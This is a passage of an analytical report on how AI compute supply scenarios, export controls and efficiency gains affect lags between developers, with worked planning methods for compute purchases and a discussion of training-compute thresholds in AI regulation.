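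However, the gap in ability on any given day does not grow. With the return on effective compute that Whitfill and colleagues estimate, a tenfold lead lets the leader's models handle tasks about 2.8 times as long as the follower's in all three scenarios. But the follower would need longer to match what the leader offers now.

### Testing the formula on today's gap

Raschka found that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models. At baseline growth, a three-month delay corresponds to an effective compute ratio of 8^0.25, or about 1.7. But the shares reported by Bogaart and colleagues imply that the United States has received about seven times as much compute as China since 2022. The formula predicts a delay of 11 months for that ratio.

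Part of the mismatch comes from using the wrong growth rate. Today's lag arose while OpenAI's compute was growing fourfold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate, rather than twofold. If efficiency also grew fourfold, effective compute grew 16-fold a year, so a three-month lag implies an effective-compute ratio of 2.

The choice of test matters more. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, which implies a ratio of about 6 to 10 at those growth rates, close to the actual gap in compute. So the formula works fairly well on tests whose questions developers have not seen, but badly on public scores.

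Methods available to every developer could partly explain the smaller gap on public scores. According to Epoch AI's data, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 6.6 × 10²⁵, or 11 times as many, though Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out nearly six months later and scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, just below GPT-5's 150. If shared methods become four times as compute-efficient each year, they would have cut the compute needed by about half in that time. The remaining sixfold difference would have to come from distillation, better engineering or errors in the estimates.

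Differences in skill between developers can be that large. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the training compute of 809 models with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. After adjusting for release date, they found that the most efficient developer needed one unit of compute to match what small developers achieved with 60. Even within one company, some models were about 40 times as efficient as others.

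Their results also support using compute ratios at the frontier, where compute accounted for 80% to 90% of the best models' performance. Efficiency mattered much more for followers trying to reach a level that others had already reached. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach one modest score fell 50-fold. The data end in March 2025, before most reasoning models came out.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the sharing. Each month the follower advances through its own research and also closes 10.6% of the remaining gap by learning from the leader. At first, this learning supplies 81% of the follower's progress. That share follows from the model's inputs, which include a six-month lag, and nobody has measured it.

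If the leader stops, the formula predicts that a follower six months behind will catch up in six months. In Gan's model, this takes 12 months, because the follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes and its own research is slow.

The formula also assumes that both developers' compute grows at the same rate and that neither has secret methods. If the leader's efficiency grew 10% faster each year than the follower's, the delay in the baseline would be about two months longer by 2030. A follower may have enough compute to train a model but too little to serve customers, as Moonshot found in July 2026.

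### The scenarios as dated paths

In the baseline, memory stays scarce through 2027, but shipments of high-bandwidth memory rise by 50% to 60% and newer chips do more work per unit of memory, so the stock of compute doubles to 100 million H100-equivalents. New memory plants start shipping in the second half of 2028, after which grid connections become the main limit. The stock reaches 200 million at the end of 2028, 400 million at the end of 2029 and 800 million at the end of 2030. Demand grows about as fast as supply, so chip rents stay roughly steady.

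The Loosening scenario starts with better methods. During 2027, AI agents take over most routine experiments at the leading laboratories, and the cost of established tasks falls so fast that customers find many new uses. Investors keep paying for 2.5-fold growth in chip sales. In 2028 and 2029, AI companies outbid phone and PC makers for factory capacity as new memory plants open. By 2030, users can no longer find enough work for these chips. Rents for chips fall and some indebted cloud companies fail, but this happens too late to stop that year's deliveries.

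Supply could tighten without a war or a blockade. Chip sales still rise by about a fifth a year, but memory makers expand cautiously and more towns reject data centres. The stock grows to about 87 million in 2027 and 131 million in 2028. New memory plants then ease the shortage less than buyers expected, because many finished chips can't be used until there is power for them. Rents rise in most years, laboratories run fewer experiments, and the stock reaches only 250 million in 2030.

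In the uneven-access scenario, world supply follows the baseline, but Chinese developers get little of it. In February 2027, data centres abroad stop renting to them to comply with the new American rule. Washington stops nearly all smuggling later that year, and Beijing keeps blocking chips that could be imported legally. IFP's 31 to 1 is a ratio of one year's supply, so the ratio of installed chips rises gradually, from 10 to 1 at the end of 2026 to 15 to 1 a year later and 28 to 1 in 2030, when the delay is 19 months.

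This path depends on stopping smuggling. If China smuggled 4% of American output, as IFP assumes it does now, the ratio of yearly supply would be only 11.7 to 1 and the delay about 14 months, hardly more than the baseline. If both governments instead allowed limited sales at 4 to 1 from 2027, the installed ratio would fall below 6 to 1 within a year.

The combined path combines the same restrictions with the slow supply of the tightening scenario. Huawei's output stays near a million H100-equivalents a year until 2028. American laboratories also run short and divert chips from free users and side projects to protect their research. The world adds fewer new chips, so older ones remain a larger share of the stock, and the installed ratio reaches only 22 to 1 in 2030. Even so, the delay is 25 months, and approaches 27 if the restrictions last.

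This path requires slow growth in Chinese production as well as a shortage in the American supply chain. The supply ratio would stay at 31 to 1 only if Chinese production grew by just a fifth a year, or about 2.2-fold by 2030. If it grew 13-fold, the growth needed to maintain that ratio in the baseline, the ratio for new supply in 2030 would be only about 5 to 1. Controls on memory and chipmaking tools would therefore have to hold for the whole period, which is doubtful after 2028.

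### What the scenarios mean for five actors

The delays in the table are for the end of 2030 and come from the formula, without any adjustment for shared methods.

| Actor | Baseline | Loosening | Tightening | Uneven access (31 to 1) | Tight and uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with its own chips | Grows with the market | Large gains in ability, then idle chips | Keeps its supply and gains on renters | Weaker Chinese competition | Largest lead, but slow growth |
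| Laboratory that rents | Depends on its contracts | Stuck with expensive old leases | About 8 months behind the owner | Weaker Chinese competition | Behind the owner, far ahead of China |
| Chinese open-weight developer | 13 months behind | 9 months behind | 18 months behind | 19 months behind | 25 months behind |
| European public programme on a fixed budget | 20 months behind | 17 months behind | 18–31 months behind | 20 months behind if US licences continue | 18–31 months behind, with a risk of refusal |
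| Small application firm | Cheaper tasks, steady competition | Very cheap tasks, price war | Expensive access to the best models | Fewer good open-weight models | Expensive models and few alternatives |

The two laboratories start with equal compute. In the tightening scenario, the owner's compute grows 1.7-fold a year and the renter's 1.3-fold, perhaps because cloud companies serve their own researchers first. By 2030 the owner has 2.9 times as much, which amounts to a lead of about eight months. The renter could avoid this by signing enough firm contracts.

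The European programme starts with a tenth of the leader's compute and has the same budget every year. Better hardware lets that budget buy 1.5 times as much compute each year. The leader's compute advantage grows from 10 to 32 times in the baseline and to 77 times when supply loosens, because the leader's spending rises faster. But progress is also faster when supply loosens, so the programme trails the leader by slightly less time than in the baseline. In a shortage, the programme keeps its position relative to the leader only if sellers pass on hardware gains. If they keep those gains as profit, it falls 31 months behind.

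How much this matters depends on what the programme is for. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that, on any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers, a developer on a fixed budget eventually catches up with one whose spending keeps growing. On measures without a maximum, such as the length of task a model can complete, the gap can persist or grow. A hospital network that needs accurate summaries of patient records can therefore manage with the programme's models after a few years. A research institute that wants agents to run month-long projects will probably remain behind.

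Today's work gets cheaper for the small firm even in a shortage. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some software engineers use up to $300 worth of tokens a day. At that rate, tokens for 20 engineers would cost a firm about $1.3 million over 220 working days. If chip rents rise by a quarter each year but the computing needed for the same work falls by two-thirds, the cost falls 2.4-fold a year, to about $40,000 in 2030. The firm would still be at a disadvantage, because its competitors would have moved on to harder work with better and more expensive models.

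Open-weight models protect the firm from high prices, but perhaps less than they used to. In May 2026, output tokens from Kimi K2.6 cost a fifth as much as those from Claude Opus 4.7. By October, according to Willison, Kimi K3.1 Pro cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. If Chinese developers fell two years behind, the firm would have to rely on American open-weight models, which are now about six months behind the best closed ones.

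### Changing how much methods are shared

The delays in months are the result most sensitive to the assumptions. In the baseline, a 10 to 1 compute ratio gives a delay of 13 months, which rises to 20 if efficiency growth is halved and falls to 10 if it is doubled. The degree of sharing matters more. The next table recalculates the delays after dividing each compute ratio by the factor by which copying and distillation reduce the follower's compute needs, beyond the savings from methods everyone shares.

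| Scenario | No saving | 3-fold saving | 6-fold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (10 to 1) | 13 months | 7 months | 3 months |
| Loosening (10 to 1) | 9 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| Tightening (10 to 1) | 18 months | 10 months | 4 months |
| Uneven access (31 to 1) | 20 months | 13 months | 9 months |
| Uneven access (4 to 1) | 8 months | 2 months | None |
| Tight and uneven (31 to 1) | 27 months | 19 months | 13 months |

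Assuming that a follower needs only a sixth of the compute to match the developer it copies reproduces the three-month lag on public scores. This assumption cannot hold at every compute ratio, because a follower with a quarter of the developer's compute would then be ahead of it.

Sharing also reduces the effect of a general slowdown. Moving from the baseline to the tightening scenario adds five months to the delay without any saving, but only about one month with a sixfold saving. The effect of restricting access doesn't depend on the saving. Widening the gap from 10:1 to 31:1 adds six and a half months at baseline growth and nine in a shortage.

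The follower's delay stays steady only if the saving does, and the saving may shrink if American laboratories make distillation harder. If it fell from sixfold to threefold as the world moved from the baseline to the combined scenario, the delay would grow from 3 months to 19.

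## How to use the scenarios in decisions

In the worked example, the follower's delay ranged from zero to 27 months, depending on the scenario and on how much developers learn from each other. A contract or law that relies on one figure from that range is likely to fail. A planner can instead test a plan against each scenario and adjust it until it does tolerably well in most of them.

### Testing a plan against every scenario

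The company from the earlier examples uses a million chip-hours a month and has $1.00 of other costs per hour. It can sign a contract at $2.20 an hour, rent month by month at the market price, or split its hours evenly between the two. The last three columns give its monthly profit in millions of dollars.

| Scenario | Market rent | Selling price | All on contract | All monthly | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
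| Baseline | $2.00 | $4.00 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Glut and price war | $1.00 | $3.00 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Shortage | $3.50 | $4.00 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.15 |
| Rival with a more efficient model | $2.00 | $3.00 | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

The half-and-half plan is never the most profitable, but it has the smallest worst loss. It costs the company $2.10 an hour plus half the market rent. The company therefore loses money if rents rise above $3.80 when it sells at $4.00 an hour, or above $1.80 when it sells at $3.00. Its main danger is a price war while chips are still expensive. A company whose government might lose access to American chips should add a row for the case where the supplier cannot legally deliver, and ask for a refund clause.

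RAND's robust decision making uses a computer to do the same thing with many more futures. In *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) describe its use for a Southern California water agency whose 2005 plan had ignored climate change. They tested the plan against 200 combinations of assumptions, and it failed in about 120, meaning that costs were at least 20% above the original estimate. Costs were high when three conditions occurred together: less rain, less of it reaching the aquifers, and a larger than expected effect of climate on imported water.

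RAND then modeled the same early investments, but with the agency comparing projected supply and demand every five years and acting if the gap passed a preset threshold. Failures dropped to about 30. The agency chose a plan that also included more recycling and water storage early on, which reduced failures to 25. Most of the improvement came from deciding in advance what to watch and how to respond, although the model assumes the agency acts when it should.

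### How much capacity to build

Suppose an organisation has to choose its computing capacity before it knows demand. Demand will be 60, 100 or 160 units, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Each idle unit costs 1 and each missing unit costs 3.

| Capacity built | Cost if demand is 60 | If 100 | If 160 | Expected cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 120 | 300 | 120 | 300 |
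| 100 | 40 | 0 | 180 | 48 | 180 |
| 135 | 75 | 35 | 75 | 55 | 75 |
| 160 | 100 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 100 |

Expected cost is the average of the three costs, weighted by probability. Another unit of capacity lowers it if the chance of needing that unit is above 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%. That chance is 70% for units between 60 and 100 and 20% beyond 100, so expected cost is lowest at 100 units, where it is 48.

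Regret is the difference between what a choice costs and what the best choice would have cost, had the organisation known demand in advance. Here the best choice always costs nothing, so regret equals cost. To make the largest regret as small as possible, the organisation sets the regret from low demand equal to the regret from high demand:

*Q* − 60 = 3(160 − *Q*)

This gives *Q* = 135. Building 135 instead of 100 costs the organisation 7 more on average but cuts its largest regret from 180 to 75.

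Expected cost is the better rule for an organisation that makes many similar decisions, can afford the worst outcome and has evidence for its probabilities. A cloud company that orders servers every quarter is a good example. But the rule can be very sensitive to those probabilities. If the chance of high demand were 26% instead of 20%, the choice with the lowest expected cost would be 160 units instead of 100, and few people can forecast AI demand that precisely.

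The smallest-regret rule suits a single large commitment, such as a country's only public data centre, when planners agree on the plausible range but not on the probabilities. Its weakness is that only the highest and lowest scenarios affect the answer. Raising the highest scenario from 160 to 200 moves the answer from 135 to 165, however unlikely that scenario is.

Other methods need only partial information about demand, such as its average and spread. *Regret in the Newsvendor Model with Partial Information* derives the smallest-regret quantities for a planner in that position. Andersson, Jörnsten and colleagues (2013) call such rules conservative in *A maximum entropy approach to the newsvendor problem with partial information*, and instead use the probability distribution that assumes least beyond the known average and spread. In this example, that is close to a normal curve with an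 average of 100 and a standard deviation of 35, and the cheapest capacity is about 123. If the planner knows only the range, their method treats every level of demand from 60 to 160 as equally likely, and the cheapest capacity is 135 again. So a planner who doubts the probabilities has good reason to build somewhat more than 100.

Both rules treat all costs alike, but an organisation pays for idle chips in cash, while a shortage often means only lost profit. If paying for more than 50 idle units would bankrupt a firm, it should not build more than 110, whichever rule it prefers.

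### Committing in stages

An organisation can build some capacity now and decide on the rest later. Suppose it builds 100 units and pays 0.2 per unit to reserve power and floor space for another 60. If demand turns out high, it installs the extra chips. They arrive late, so each still costs 1 in lost business, instead of 3. The total cost is 52 if demand is low, 12 if it is medium and 72 if it is high. The expected cost is 36 and the largest regret is 72, both lower than for simply building 100 or 135 units.

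The reservation is worth buying if its price per unit is below the chance of using it multiplied by the saving, which here is 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 0.4. The reservation has no value if the organisation notices high demand too late to act.

Organisations should usually first reserve whatever takes longest to get. According to Bain (2025), new electricity supply can take four years or longer to bring into service, while chips typically take about six months. Power and buildings also cost less than chips. In Anthropic's project with Google's TPUs, the sites needed less than half as much borrowing as the chips. A company that secures the site and orders chips in batches therefore keeps most of its money uncommitted.

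A company can stagger its contracts in the same way. If a third of them end each year and market rents jump from $2.00 to $3.50, its average rent rises only to $2.50 in the first year. It can also move a third of its work to better chips every year.

Adapting software to run on several kinds of chip lets a company switch suppliers, but the work is expensive. If it cost $3 million, a company that spends $10 million a year on chips and saves 20% by switching would recover the money in 18 months. A smaller company can get some of the same protection by keeping a set of test tasks to check quickly whether another model is good enough.

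The right to resell capacity protects a company well if it loses its own customers, but much less in a glut. A company paying $2.20 an hour under contract could recover $2.00 in a normal market but only $1.00 in a glut, when many others are selling too. Resale can also justify building more. In the capacity example, if resale halved the cost of idle units, building 160 units instead of 100 would have the lowest expected cost.

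### Signposts

Staged plans need signposts, which are observable measures with thresholds that the planner sets in advance. Rental prices are the easiest to follow. Silicon Data tracks rents for individual chips, publishes the future rents that current prices imply, and produces several daily indexes, including the *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*. For spending, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* collects research on construction times and finance, including a June 2026 finding that the five hyperscalers' combined capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

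The thresholds below are starting points, which each organisation should adjust to its own decision.

| Signpost | Source | Frequency | Proposed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent for one chip model | Silicon Data | Daily, averaged by month | Up 15% in six months (shortage) or down 30% (glut) |
| Memory contract prices | TrendForce | Quarterly | Two falls in a row before 2028 (loosening), or a rise above 10% after mid-2028 (tightening) |
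| Delivery times for chips and power | Suppliers' quotes | Quarterly | 50% longer than the plan assumes |
| Hyperscaler capital spending against operating cash flow | Company accounts | Quarterly | Above 100% for two quarters, followed by spending cuts at two of the five |
| Export rules | BIS notices and shipment data | Monthly | A new licence requirement for planned chips or sites, or approved chips that fail to arrive for three months |
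| Open-weight lag | Private benchmarks | At each major release | Above 12 months or below 6 |
| Price per fixed capability | The organisation's own test tasks | Quarterly | A yearly fall of less than 2-fold or more than 8-fold |

Memory prices, delivery times and spending plans give the earliest warning, because they concern hardware that will come into use months or years later. Chip rental prices show how scarce chips are now. The open-weight lag and the price of a fixed capability are late indicators, since the lag can be measured only after open-weight models have caught up. Export rules may give little notice. The American rule of November 2026, for example, gave existing data centres 90 days.

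GPU rental prices can easily mislead planners. In mid-October 2026, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour at specialised cloud companies, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A planner with a $3.00 threshold would have reached opposite conclusions from the two figures. Weekly changes are also noisy. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that the implied rental prices of two closely related Nvidia chips moved in opposite directions in the same week.

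Old chips also lose value without a glut. If the work new chips do per dollar grows 1.5 times each year and sellers pass on the gain, an H100's rent should fall about 18% in six months. The table therefore sets its threshold at a 30% fall. Comparing rents across contract lengths also helps. If immediate rental costs far more per hour than a two-year contract, buyers and sellers probably expect the shortage to ease. EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026) describes data that separate immediate rental from one- and two-year terms.

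Other signposts can also mislead. Capital spending can exceed cash flow in a healthy boom, so the ratio of the two shows dependence on outside money, not a glut. Memory orders can exaggerate demand, and export approvals can be a poor guide to deliveries, as with the H200 in 2026.

If each of seven signposts independently had a 10% chance of a false alarm in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 52%. A sensible rule is therefore to spend only small sums, such as the price of a power reservation, after one signal, and to make large commitments only after two signals of different kinds, such as memory prices and delivery times.

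### Rules triggered by training compute

Governments face a similar choice of thresholds when they decide which AI models to regulate. The EU's AI Act applies extra requirements to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that training compute is a convenient measure because developers decide roughly how much to use before training, and auditors can check the amount afterwards. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using training compute only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely.

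If training runs keep growing, a fixed training-compute threshold will catch more and more models. Epoch AI's median scenario projected over 200 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by 2030. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) expected 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to handle large numbers of models or raise the threshold over time.

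Raising the threshold became much less attractive in 2026. Most of the year's Claude models stayed below 10²⁶ operations, so a higher threshold would miss more of the models that matter. IT之家 reports that, according to Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, fell outside regulation because of reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold. Anthropic had supported 10²⁶ as a starting point in California, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵.

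The effect of lowering a compute threshold tenfold does not last long. If methods become four times as efficient each year, as in the baseline, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need only 10²⁵ after 20 months. The same reduction takes 13 months in the loosening scenario and 25 in the tightening one. Under uneven access, followers have a strong incentive to do more with less compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which scored close to GPT-5, would already fall below the lower threshold.

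The count of operations also leaves out much of what makes models capable. Pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its law. OpenAI's o1 later scored 77% on a science exam, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, after additional training that probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. When developers distil a large model into a small one, regulators usually count only the small model's training. Epoch AI gives an early example in which the small model kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its compute. Tools such as web search improve a finished model without further training.

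Lowering the threshold brings in smaller companies. If H100s cost $2.74 an hour and reach 40% of peak speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $190 million in rent, and one of 10²⁵ costs about $19 million, which many start-ups could afford. The investor David Sacks objects that an Anthropic-drafted bill with the 10²⁵ threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

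Anthropic (2026) tried to avoid this in its June policy framework by adding a second test, which would limit the rules to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (2026) counts four companies that meet both tests, and possibly Meta. The second test makes Sacks's objection weak for now, but a small developer with an unusually efficient method would not be covered. The framework therefore proposes a review at least once a year and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

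Pretraining loss is another possible trigger, and OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that laboratories use it, with other measurements, to set common limits. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it misses much of the same progress. Regulators would do better to keep compute and spending as a first filter and add capability tests, so that the rules can also apply to a model below the threshold.

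International agreements that rely on monitoring large data centres have a harder problem, because an unmonitored site may be able to train a dangerous model. backslashN calls the disclosure about Claude "really bad news" for them. According to a reply in the same thread, this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, and a model as good as Claude Fable 5 would still take about 10²⁶ operations, though that figure is a guess. If efficiency grows fourfold each year, the requirement would fall to 10²⁵ within two years. Inspectors would then have to look for sites with about 10,000 H100s instead of 100,000, assuming a one-month training run.

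### Time to prepare before a capability spreads

A dangerous capability can spread when a developer publishes a model that has it, or when smaller groups can afford to train their own. The first column of times below uses the delays from the worked scenarios, which range from a sixfold saving through copying to no saving. The second column assumes a group with a hundredth of the original training budget. Its costs fall as methods improve and, except in a shortage, as hardware improves 1.5-fold a year.

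| Scenario | Until an open-weight follower has it | Until the small group can train it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3–13 months | 31 months |
| Loosening | 2–9 months | 22 months |
| Tightening | 4–18 months | 50 months |
| Uneven access (31 to 1) | 9–20 months | 31 months |
| Tight and uneven | 13–27 months | 50 months |

CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated that the cost of training a model to a given capability was falling about 1,000-fold in five years. At that rate, the small group would need about 40 months. In every scenario, though, the open-weight model is released before then, so defences have to be ready by its release.

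Anthropic notes that the most important defences, such as disease surveillance and stockpiles, take years to build, so even in the slowest scenario governments would have to start before any model has the capability they are defending against. Restricting access to chips gives them some of that time, but only if it also slows copying. Patching software is faster, so a few months matter a great deal. If a developer tells governments about a new capability during testing instead of at release, defenders gain however long the developer holds the model back.

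### When public compute is worth buying

Public compute is most useful in a shortage, when suppliers serve universities and small firms last, but it also costs the most then. If supply loosens, grants for renting chips would probably help these users more cheaply. If access is unequal, chips already in the country keep working after a supplier's government stops new sales, though their owner cannot easily replace them.

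A programme can hedge by securing a site and power first, then buying chips in stages. Suppose its budget would buy 30 units today. Buying them all now provides 150 unit-years of computing over five years. If the programme instead spends a third of the budget in each of the first three years and hardware improves 1.5-fold a year, it gets 177.5 unit-years, or 18% more. If a shortage cancels those improvements, so that each third of the budget still buys only 10 units, it gets 120 unit-years, or 20% less. A government that expects a long shortage should therefore buy more of its chips at the start.

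The programme's purpose matters as much as its timing. In most scenarios, a programme with a fixed budget would fall further behind the largest developers in compute, so it is a poor way to build frontier models. It is better suited to work that needs steady access to compute more than it needs the largest machines, including research that checks companies' claims about their own models.
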